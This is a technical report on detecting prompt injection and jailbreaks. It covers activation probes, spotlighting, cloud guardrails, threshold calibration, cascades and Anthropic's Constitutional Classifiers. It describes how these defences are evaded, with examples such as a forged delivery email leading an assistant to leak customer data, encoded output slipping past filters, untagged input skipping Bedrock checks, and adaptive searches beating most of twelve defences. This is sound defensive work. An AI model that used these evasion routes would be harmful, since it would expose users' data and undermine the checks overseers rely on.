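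A judge takes about a second per item, according to Kale and Vishwanath. It also costs more than a small classifier. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, judging all 3 billion of the shop's monthly tokens would cost $1,500, compared with about $300 for Model Armor. Companies therefore often reserve the judge for text that a cheaper detector has flagged.

### Detectors that read the model's internal activations

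While a language model processes text, it computes a list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These numbers, called activations, contain information about the task the model is preparing to do. Abdelnabi and colleagues built a detector called TaskTracker that compares them before and after the model takes in outside text:

1. The model processes the user's request alone, and TaskTracker records the activations at the last token.
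2. The model processes the request together with the outside text, and TaskTracker records the activations again.
3. TaskTracker subtracts the first set from the second.
4. A simple classifier scores the difference, and the application applies a threshold.

If the email has given the model a second task, the difference should show it, even if the wording is unusual. The researchers trained the classifier on ordinary instructions inserted into documents, without any jailbreaks or malicious requests, and it still detected those in tests. On six models, its AUROC was above 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so guessing would give 0.5. TaskTracker also outperformed the 2024 version of Prompt Shields. However, its harmless documents were encyclopaedia-style paragraphs from question-answering datasets, which rarely ask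 the reader to do anything, whereas business emails often do.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) compares an activation detector with an off-the-shelf text classifier on a test set that includes deliberately difficult harmless texts. The activation detector reached an AUROC of 0.993, and the text classifier reached 0.709.

Kale and Vishwanath got a less encouraging result with "probes", simple classifiers that read the activations once, just before an agent acts. They tested probes on six open models in AgentDojo, including on harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Probes with standard training flagged a median of 90% of these harmless instructions, partly because the attacks in the training data came at predictable points in a conversation and made the text longer. Seven simple statistics about position and length, which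 require no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on the usual test.

The researchers then added harmless examples to the training data, both the same conversations without the attack and harmless text in the attack's formatting. False alarms on instructions to human readers fell from 90% to 33%. In applications absent from the training data, the false-alarm rate was 15%, but the retrained probes caught only 58% of plain-text attacks there, compared with 95% for the standard probes. The delivery company's email is also plain text, so a retrained probe might miss a forged one. A probe also can't identify who wrote the email. At best it shows that the model is treating the email as an instruction, which is useful to know whether the email is genuine or forged.

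*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that a probe adds very little delay or computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. TaskTracker needs an extra pass over the user's request. All these methods need access to the model's internals while it runs, as *DriftNet* (2026) points out. A company that hosts an open model has that access, as does the provider of a closed model. Anthropic runs probes on tool results in many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath. The shop can't add its own probes because it rents a closed model through an API.

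### Marking untrusted text as data

Spotlighting changes outside text before the model receives it. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested three versions. "Delimiting" puts special symbols before and after the document. "Datamarking" replaces every space with an unusual character. "Encoding" converts the whole document into another notation, such as base-64, which a capable model can decode. In each version, the application's standing instructions explain the change and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

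In tests on 1,000 documents containing simple injected instructions, datamarking cut the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo in a summarising task from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at its ordinary work, whereas GPT-4 handled encoded text well. The tests used fixed attacks on models from 2023, and Nasr and colleagues have since shown that such markings are much weaker when the attacker adapts.

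In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google researchers tested a defence that inserts a marker after every eight characters of an email. The markers may have worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an attack, and the model may not have learned to distrust the marked text at all. The researchers expected the defence to work less well in some languages.

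Spotlighting is a preventive measure and produces no score or alert. Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* presents it as improving Prompt Shields' ability to detect and block attacks, but the technical documentation describes only how it changes the document. Any customer can mark text in its own application. Microsoft's ready-made version, still in preview, encodes documents in base-64 and is off by default. Microsoft doesn't charge separately for it, but the encoded document uses more tokens and may exceed the model's input limit. The model also occasionally mentions the encoding in its responses, which can confuse users.

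Marking the delivery company's email should make the assistant less likely to send the note when the employee wanted only a summary. If the employee wanted the assistant to answer routine requests, the marking would hinder it, because the model has instructions to ignore requests in marked text.

### Prompt Shields, Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor

To the customer, prompt-attack detection in the three cloud products works like a trained classifier that takes in text and returns a verdict. The products differ in how much control the customer has over that verdict.

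Prompt Shields has one detector for user prompts and another for documents, which can also check tool results. singhabhi describes the jailbreak detector as a binary classifier, and the customer receives only "true" or "false", not a confidence level. If false alarms are too frequent, the customer can record detections without blocking them or, as Microsoft suggests, exempt trusted sources from document scanning. Exemptions are risky for email because if the shop exempted the delivery company, emails from an intruder in that company's mailbox would also go unscanned.

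Bedrock's filter covers jailbreaks, attempts to override the developer's instructions and, in its more advanced Standard tier, attempts to extract those instructions. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists four filter strengths: None, Low, Medium and High, with High applying the most filtering. Model Armor also has a setting called High, but it flags only near-certain attacks. Its strictest setting is "Low and above", which flags anything slightly suspicious. A team that copied "High" from Bedrock to Model Armor could weaken its protection without noticing.

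Google Cloud suggests starting Model Armor's injection filter at Medium and moving to High if it raises too many false alarms. It also recommends beginning with "Inspect only", which records violations without blocking them, but this mode is useful only if Cloud Logging is on. In blocking mode, Model Armor returns a verdict that the calling application or service must enforce, so the prompt still goes through if developers call the API and ignore the verdict.

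AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a more flexible API, launched in seven regions in June 2026, with separate checks for the three kinds of prompt attack. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the API returns a numeric score for each check and blocks nothing, so the customer can choose its own threshold.

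An application can also switch off Bedrock's filter by accident. A developer's instructions to a model can closely resemble an attack, so AWS has developers put tags around the user's text to show the filter which part to check. With InvokeModel, the filter doesn't check for prompt attacks if there are no tags. This probably explains why Classmethod's guardrail blocked an attack sent through the Converse API but not through InvokeModel. A retrieved email outside the tags also goes unchecked, even if the customer's message is inside them. For agents built on AgentCore, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes a way to screen the inputs and outputs of tool calls.

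Long documents are another weak point. A June 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* listed a limit of 2,000 tokens, or about 8,000 characters, for the injection filter. Beyond that, accuracy fell but the service returned no error. The limit may have changed, so the shop should check the current one and split longer documents.

Model Armor checks each prompt and response separately, without the earlier conversation. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) reports that on 29 November AWS announced a prompt-attack check that also uses the application's standing instructions and earlier messages. In AWS's example, someone tells a coding agent to ignore generated files, an ordinary request that might look like an attack without that context. The same context could help with the delivery company's email if the employee's request is part of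 it. The preview is open only to selected customers in two US regions, and AWS has published no accuracy figures.

### Minimum settings across an organisation

A company with many applications can't rely on every developer to configure a filter correctly. On AWS, administrators can enforce a guardrail centrally and can limit it to a group of accounts. If several guardrails apply to the same call, Bedrock enforces all of them, so a team can add its own checks to the central ones. AWS also claims in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) that Guardrails can block up to 88% of harmful content, but that figure is not the share of prompt attacks that they detect. Central enforcement covers model calls through Bedrock. For a model that runs elsewhere, developers have to call the guardrail through a separate API, as AWS explains in *Amazon Bedrock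 Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025).

Google's "floor settings" are easier to bypass. They set minimum requirements for Model Armor templates, which are the sets of filters that applications use. Model Armor rejects a new or edited template that is less strict. But a project's own settings override those of the organisation or folder above it, according to Google Cloud's *קביעת הגדרות אבטחה מינימליות*, the Hebrew edition of the guide to floor settings. A project administrator can also disable the inherited minimum. The company should therefore limit who holds the role that can change these settings, and check each project for overrides. Floor settings can also screen calls to Gemini models directly, but administrators have to turn this on for each project.

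On Azure, administrators assign a guardrail with Prompt Shields to individual model deployments or agents, so the shop should keep a list of those deployments and agents for its checks.

### Responses and streamed output

Google Cloud recommends separate templates for prompts and responses because they carry different risks. The response filter can catch the result of an attack that the prompt filter missed. Some newer classifiers evaluate the prompt and response together.

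Model Armor doesn't decode text before checking it, so encoded responses can get past it. AWS addresses this by screening prompts, where the Standard tier of its filter looks for requests for encoded output. According to AWS, Bedrock's content filters don't check the model's reasoning, so the shop shouldn't show that text to customers unless it screens it separately.

If a forged email got the assistant to send the delivery note, the assistant might reply to the employee only that it had sent the document. That reply contains no personal data and would pass the response filter. The customer's address would be in the outgoing email, so the shop has to screen that as well. Because a genuine delivery note contains the same kind of data, the application would still need to check the recipient.

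Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying the first words while the model is still producing the rest. By default, Bedrock holds back each part of the answer until the guardrail has checked it, which adds some delay. In the faster asynchronous mode, the user receives each part immediately while the check runs in the background. If the guardrail finds a problem, it blocks the rest of the answer, but the user may already have read the offending part. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that this mode can't mask sensitive information. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a similar choice in OpenAI's guardrails software, which by default finishes every check before showing any of the answer. A shop whose assistant has access to customers' addresses should accept the delay of checking first.

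### Images, audio and other languages

Defender doesn't check for instructions written in customers' photographs, but Bedrock's prompt-attack filter can check images as well as text if the shop selects both. Microsoft's setup instructions for Prompt Shields list no image option. Model Armor can screen images in three common formats, up to 4 megabytes each, but only in its US and EU multi-regions. Its ordinary screening calls take one image at a time and don't screen an image sent with text, so the shop would have to send the photograph and the customer's question separately. It would also have to watch for a "failure" result, which means Model Armor didn't screen the image. Model Armor screens the text of PDF and Word files, but not the images embedded in them.

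Model Armor doesn't support audio or video. A shop that accepts voice messages can transcribe them and screen the transcript. This works best if the assistant receives only the transcript, because a model that processes the recording may pick up words the transcription missed.

Language support depends on the product and sometimes on how the customer configures it. In April 2026, Microsoft still listed eight languages in which it had specifically trained and tested Prompt Shields: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. The service accepts many others, but Microsoft says the quality may vary and advises customers to run their own tests. Model Armor can screen several languages if the customer enables multi-language detection.

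Bedrock's Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. According to an AWS post from June 2025, republished by HKU SPACE as *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the Standard tier supports more than 60 languages, but Classic is the default. A German shop that keeps the default therefore has a filter that doesn't support its customers' language. Standard can process text in other AWS regions, so a company with rules about where its data may go should check this before switching.

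## Setting thresholds and combining cheap detectors with expensive ones

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. Because harmless requests far outnumber attacks, even a low false positive rate can produce more alerts than staff can read.

### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

Precision is the share of alerts that concern real attacks. It depends on recall, the false positive rate and the base rate. Out of N requests, a detector flags N × base rate × recall attacks and N × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate harmless requests. Dividing the number of flagged attacks by the total number of flags removes N:

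precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

If a service receives a million requests a day and one in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with 60% recall catches 60 of the 100 attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so its precision is 0.6%. Lowering that rate to 0.05% cuts the false alarms to about 500 and raises precision to almost 11%. If an analyst needs three minutes per alert, the first setting creates about 500 hours of work a day and the second 28. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.006%.

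Stefan Axelsson made this argument about network intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false positive rates of around 1%.

Tests that contain too many attacks can hide how many false alerts a detector would raise when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One detector they trained had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision also depended on the harmless sessions in the test, falling from 11.7% when they were all ordinary to 3.9% when they were all chosen to resemble attacks. *Dos and Don'ts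 of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends discussing false positives in relation to the base rate, so that readers can estimate the workload.

### What a lower false positive rate costs in recall

The worked example kept recall at 60% for both false positive rates, but in practice a stricter threshold also misses more attacks. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) chose an acceptable false positive rate and then searched for the threshold that produced it. The table applies their measured recall to the service with a million daily requests and 100 attacks.

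| False positive rate | Recall | Attacks caught per day | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 48 | 500 | 8.7% |

Moving from the first row to the last removes 95% of the false alerts but also half of the true detections. This detector had an AUROC of 0.998, so even a nearly perfect AUROC doesn't guarantee good recall at the false positive rates a large service needs.

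A vendor's figures may not carry over to another company's traffic. Meta reported that its PromptGuard classifier caught 71% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. On the PromptShield benchmark, it caught 12.8% at about the same false positive rate, and reaching that rate required raising its threshold from the default of 0.5 to 0.99988.

### Calibrating on the application's own traffic

A team calibrates a detector by choosing a threshold from the detector's scores on known examples. The shop, which gets 100,000 requests a day, can score one day's harmless traffic. If it accepts a false positive rate of 0.05%, it sets the threshold at the fiftieth-highest score. It should then check the rate on another day's traffic, because a threshold usually looks better on the data used to choose it. Jacob and colleagues chose their threshold on the same data they used to report results, and wrote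 that they should have used a separate set.

A small sample is almost useless for measuring such low rates. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.05% flags one harmless request in 2,000, so a test on 1,000 requests will probably produce no false positives. A detector with twice that rate would also produce none in more than a third of such tests. On a full day of the shop's traffic, the first detector would produce 50 false positives on average, and the actual count would usually fall between about 36 and 64.

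Live traffic is unlabelled, so someone has to read the flagged requests and remove the real attacks from the count of false positives. Recall is harder to measure because the missed attacks are scattered among the unflagged requests. In the million-request example, there are 40 among almost a million, or about one in every 25,000. The shop therefore needs a separate set of attacks from public benchmarks and its own past incidents, and the recall estimate will apply only to attacks of those kinds.

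The harmless examples should include some that look suspicious, such as a customer asking how the assistant protects their account. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). It flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they had collected from public sources. They tried every threshold on three types of detector, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. The prompts were a stress test, so the false positive rate on normal traffic would be much lower, but a company whose customers often write about security could face a similar problem.

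Shire and Kim also trained the same detector five times with different random starting points. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so a team that retrains its detector but keeps the old threshold could get very different results. Changes to the application can have the same effect. Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names from their detectors to imitate an agent with new tools. With the threshold unchanged, one detector's false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and another's from 4.5% to 74%. The shop should therefore recalibrate its threshold whenever it replaces the detector or gives its assistant new tools.

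### Silent trial runs

Before turning on blocking, the shop can test a guardrail on live traffic with Model Armor's "Inspect only" setting or the Bedrock equivalent, which AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls "detect mode". Each result in detect mode shows what the guardrail found, the confidence level and the filter strength applied. In AWS's example, a content filter set to High would have blocked a text that was flagged with only Low confidence. If the shop doesn't want to block such texts, it can reduce the filter strength and repeat the test.

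Google Cloud suggests starting at Medium, while Microsoft advises starting with restrictive settings and relaxing them later. The shop can safely follow Microsoft's advice in a silent trial, because a strict filter that blocks nothing adds only the work of reading its log. Prompt Shields customers have no numeric threshold to adjust afterwards, but they can still use the trial to decide whether to block, only record detections, or add another check.

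Some false positives will appear only after blocking begins. Google Cloud suggests giving users a way to report wrongly blocked messages. A shop could do this by linking to a human agent in the refusal message, which would also help a customer who was blocked while trying to return a parcel.

### Separate thresholds for reporting and blocking

A false alert takes an analyst a few minutes to check, but a wrong block stops a customer immediately, so it makes sense to require a higher score for blocking than for reporting. AWS suggests using the scores from Bedrock's newer detection API, which run from 0 to 1, to decide whether to block a request, retry it or send it to a person for review.

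Suppose the shop reports requests that score above 0.7 and blocks those above 0.95, and calibration shows false positive rates of 0.05% and 0.01% at the two thresholds. On a typical day, it would raise about 50 false alerts and wrongly block about 10 customer messages. If a request scores above 0.7 and the assistant is about to do something the shop cannot undo, such as emailing a delivery note to an outsider, the assistant could wait until an employee approves.

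A team can also choose a threshold by weighting each type of error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, weights the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the share of attacks missed. These weights apply to rates, and harmless requests are far more common than attacks, so if one request in 10,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as 1,000 false positives. The paper gives much less weight to false positives on security questions that resemble attacks, because it treats occasional mistakes there as acceptable.

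### How a cascade saves money

A cascade is a sequence of detectors in which one that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. Because early flags only lead to another check, the team can set the first detector's threshold low and tolerate many false positives.

Suppose the expensive detector costs 3 cents per thousand requests and the cheap one costs 1 cent. If the cheap detector sends 10% of the traffic to the expensive one, the two together cost 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 cents per thousand requests, 57% less than running the expensive detector on everything. The cheap detector accounts for about 77% of that total, so halving its price would save 38%, while halving the traffic it passes on would save only 12%.

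A cascade also limits delay. Microsoft estimates that a guardrail adds 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where it checks a request. In this example, if the second stage is a slower LLM judge, only one request in ten waits for it.

If the cascade blocks a request only when both detectors flag it, false positives fall, but so does recall. Suppose the first detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless requests. The second then confirms 90% of the attacks it receives and 0.5% of the harmless requests. For the million-request service:

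- Of 100 attacks, 95 reach the second detector, which confirms about 86.
- Of 999,900 harmless requests, about 100,000 reach the second detector, which flags about 500.

The combined false positive rate is 0.05%, and the combined recall is 85.5%, lower than either stage's alone. The second detector cannot catch the five attacks that the first one cleared. The team also has to measure the second detector's rates on the traffic it receives. If both detectors tend to flag the same harmless security questions, the second will clear fewer of them than a test on ordinary traffic suggests. Blocking when either detector flags a request raises both recall and false positives.

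The Gemini researchers used two thresholds for their first detector, a probe on the model's activations. They cleared requests with low scores, flagged those with very high scores immediately, and sent the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty was large. Flagging the highest scores immediately saves money, but it means the language model doesn't check those requests.

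### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built a cascade to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first generation of this defence, which did not yet use a cascade. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content, had language models generate examples of both, and trained classifiers on the examples. One classifier read the prompt, and the other read only the response, updating its score at every token so that it could stop an answer midway.

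Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that works on most questions in a subject area. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, no participant got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests. An improved version raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

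Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, developed the next generation in three steps.

Further testing had uncovered attacks in which the prompt and the response each looked harmless on its own. The researchers therefore began by replacing the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the response in light of it as the model writes. This made successful attacks rarer but cost 50% more to run than the older design.

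To reduce the cost, they added a cascade. A smaller exchange classifier, about a third as expensive as the main one, screened all traffic and passed on roughly 10%, the same proportions as in the cost example above. The total cost fell by a factor of 5.4. A newer main classifier accounted for a factor of three, and the other changes, including the cascade, accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

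Since the first stage now used most of the compute, the researchers replaced it with a probe that reads the activations Claude computes anyway. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is less likely to trigger it. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The probe needs almost no extra compute, so the total falls from about 43% to 5.5% of the compute needed to run the main classifier on all traffic, which matches the eightfold reduction the researchers reported.

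For exchanges passed to the second stage, the final system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%, so a very confident score from the probe can outweigh an uncertain one from the classifier. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the two detectors tended to make different mistakes, and together they stopped more attacks than either did alone. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

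#### How the red-teamers tested each version

Anthropic gave red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, API access to guarded Claude models and eight forbidden questions, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. Language models graded each answer against a list of details that an unguarded model would provide. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

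| Version | Cost relative to older design | Production traffic refused | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

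The paper estimates total red-team time only for the final version, at 1,736 hours. For the other versions, it gives the time people spent finding particular attacks. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier and took 100 hours to find. The five vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the single one in the final version took 30. No attack in the programme got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail from either of the last two versions.

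The evidence that the final version is the most robust is weaker than the table suggests. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed four of the questions and the reward structure before testing the last two versions. The evidence for the cost savings is much stronger.

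Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The table's count of five doesn't include these. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) later described a fully automated search that got past Constitutional Classifiers. A low rate of discoveries in a reward programme therefore doesn't guarantee protection against attackers with more skill or better tools.

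#### What the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% means

The final version ran as a silent trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and flagged 0.05% of it. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper and reports an 87% drop in refusals. But when the researchers rebuilt the older design for their new comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from that rebuilt version is about a third. The two intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

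These figures count all flagged traffic, which may include some real attacks, so they are not exact false positive rates. However, Anthropic's announcement describes the refusals as affecting harmless queries. At 0.05%, a service with a million daily requests would get 500 flags a day.

The same comparison shows why it matters to calibrate thresholds on one's own traffic. The researchers set the thresholds of both the older design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This gave a usable starting point, but on Anthropic's production traffic the older design refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%, less than half the target.

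### What a cloud customer can copy

A company that rents a closed model can't access the model's activations, so it can't get Anthropic's largest saving and has to pay for a first stage that processes the text separately. Most customers also lack the traffic to calibrate across millions of varied conversations and the budget to pay red-teamers for hundreds of thousands of attempts.

The shop also should not expect its own system to have a refusal rate as low as 0.05%. Few ordinary conversations resemble a request for help with chemical weapons, but business emails contain many instructions that could be mistaken for prompt injections.

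The shop could build the same cascade, with Model Armor as the first stage at its strictest setting, "Low and above". The extra false positives are easier to accept if the application sends flagged text to an LLM judge instead of blocking it immediately. At the prices assumed earlier, Model Armor would cost about $300 a month and judging 10% of the tokens another $150, compared with $1,500 for judging everything. The actual saving depends on how much text Model Armor flags, which a silent trial would show.

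The judge should receive the prompt and the proposed response together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. If the response includes a tool call, the application has to wait for the judge's verdict before running it.

The shop should test the complete application as well as each detector. During the 2025 red-teaming, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to this error. A customer's application could have a similar fault, such as continuing to display a streamed answer after the judge has flagged it.

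## Testing a detector against attackers who adapt

Calibration on known attacks measures a detector's recall for those attacks, but an adaptive attacker needs only one version of a prompt to get through. Suppose a detector misses 1% of attempts to obtain another customer's address. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, so the attack success rate is much higher when counted per goal rather than per attempt. An attacker who learns from each failure will usually need fewer attempts.

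### Why a fixed list makes a detector look strong

Fixed lists of test attacks tend to resemble the attacks developers used to train the detector. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), one of the classifiers tested caught 94% of injections that resembled its training data and 52% of those that did not, at a false positive rate of 5%. The unfamiliar injections were also fixed test data, so an adaptive attacker could probably evade detection more often.

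A list of attacks can also be too weak to show whether a detector has any effect. Nasr and colleagues ran a standard attack template from AgentDojo against an agent built on GPT-5 Mini. The template failed with every detector they tried, but it also failed with no detector. A vendor could truthfully report a 0% attack success rate for this agent, even though the model stopped every attack on its own. An automated search that adapted its attacks to the unprotected agent achieved 75% of the attack goals.

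### Twelve defences and four ways to search for attacks

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, published these results in October 2025. They attacked 12 defences, most of whose developers had reported success rates near zero. All their attacks followed the same cycle: propose a text, score the result, keep the most promising attempts and revise them. They used four families of search:

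- Gradient methods use a model's internals to calculate which changes to the text should help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks, using the scores of its earlier ones.
- Evolutionary search asks a language model to rewrite the best attempts so far.
- In human red-teaming, people do the rewriting.

The researchers chose the methods they expected to work best against each defence. They consider gradient methods unreliable and used them on only one.

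Defences that add instructions or markings to the prompt did little. Besides spotlighting, the team tested a method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and another called RPO that adds an optimised safety instruction. Attacks found by reinforcement learning beat RPO 98% of the time. Training the model on known attacks worked no better. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against one such model, MetaSecAlign, 2% of the time in its developers' tests, and the adaptive search raised that to 96%. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about, and both failed too.

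The remaining four defences were detectors of the kind a cloud customer might buy or download. The table gives their results on an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate is the share of attack goals achieved, with up to 800 attempts at each goal. The median excludes goals that the search never achieved.

| Detector | Success of static attack | Success of adaptive search | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
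|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

Google's Model Armor barely changed the result of the static attack and stopped the adaptive search on only one goal in ten. Switching the model to GPT-5 Mini helped more. The search then reached 75% of its goals without a detector and 56% with Model Armor. Both language models are from 2025, and the rates for current models may differ.

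PIGuard resisted best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without. PIGuard did much better in *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a static test of 33 detectors and general-purpose models by three researchers who don't sell guardrails. On two public collections of prompt injections, it caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. A buyer who saw only those figures would not expect the 71% attack success rate or the lost tasks. *BELLS-O* left out program-optimised attacks because such prompts are tied to the model used to find them.

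The human contest had 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 entrants. Entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text, but they didn't know that a defence might be in place. On the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

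The contest also shows why a test should count the goals attackers achieve as well as the share of attempts that succeed. On one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers, and a different mix of participants or more practice may explain the higher rate.

### How much help the attackers had

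After each attempt, the automated search received the detector's verdict and confidence score, the agent's output, and a progress rating from 1 to 10 from another language model. Someone who emails a hidden instruction to the shop's assistant gets almost none of this feedback, though they would notice if the delivery note arrived. A support chat user can at least read the replies and tell a refusal from an answer.

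But attackers can get some of the missing feedback elsewhere. They can download PromptGuard, and any Google Cloud customer can send text to Model Armor and read the verdict. An attacker could practise on either one and send the shop only the version of the attack that worked, so the shop would have no failed attempts to investigate.

The search worked better when it had knowledge of the defence, but it often succeeded without any. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. On one model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time with no knowledge of how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

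The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, so the assumption of ample computing power matters less than it might seem. The results are good evidence that a determined attacker with good feedback can beat these detectors, but they don't show how often an attacker without that feedback would succeed.

The researchers still consider detectors useful. Detectors are easy to add, and they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. But many of the successful injections read like ordinary workplace instructions, so a detector that caught them would also flag many harmless messages. The delivery company's email poses the same problem.

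### Published tests of the cloud products

Published detection rates for the three cloud products vary widely between tests. In *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, a test by the consultancy Wavestone, three cloud guardrails each blocked between 95% and 97% of prompts from an automated testing tool. On the leaderboard *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, Prompt Shields caught 27.9% of attacks, Model Armor 10.7% and Bedrock Guardrails 5.7%.

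The choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap. Wavestone concentrated on harmful content and privacy breaches, which are easier to recognise than an injection in polite business language. Thresholds also matter. On the leaderboard, Bedrock flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, while the top product caught 84.6% of attacks but flagged 16.3% of harmless prompts. A shop with 100,000 harmless requests a day could not use a detector that wrongly stopped about 16,000 of them.

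That top product belongs to GuardionAI, a competitor of the cloud providers. NeuralTrust, another competitor, claims to detect jailbreaks better than Bedrock by 18 percentage points and better than Prompt Shields by 59, at matched false positive rates. The leaderboard places Prompt Shields above Bedrock, but NeuralTrust's figures imply the reverse. *DeepContext* (2026) also tests all three cloud products, but as baselines for its own new detector.

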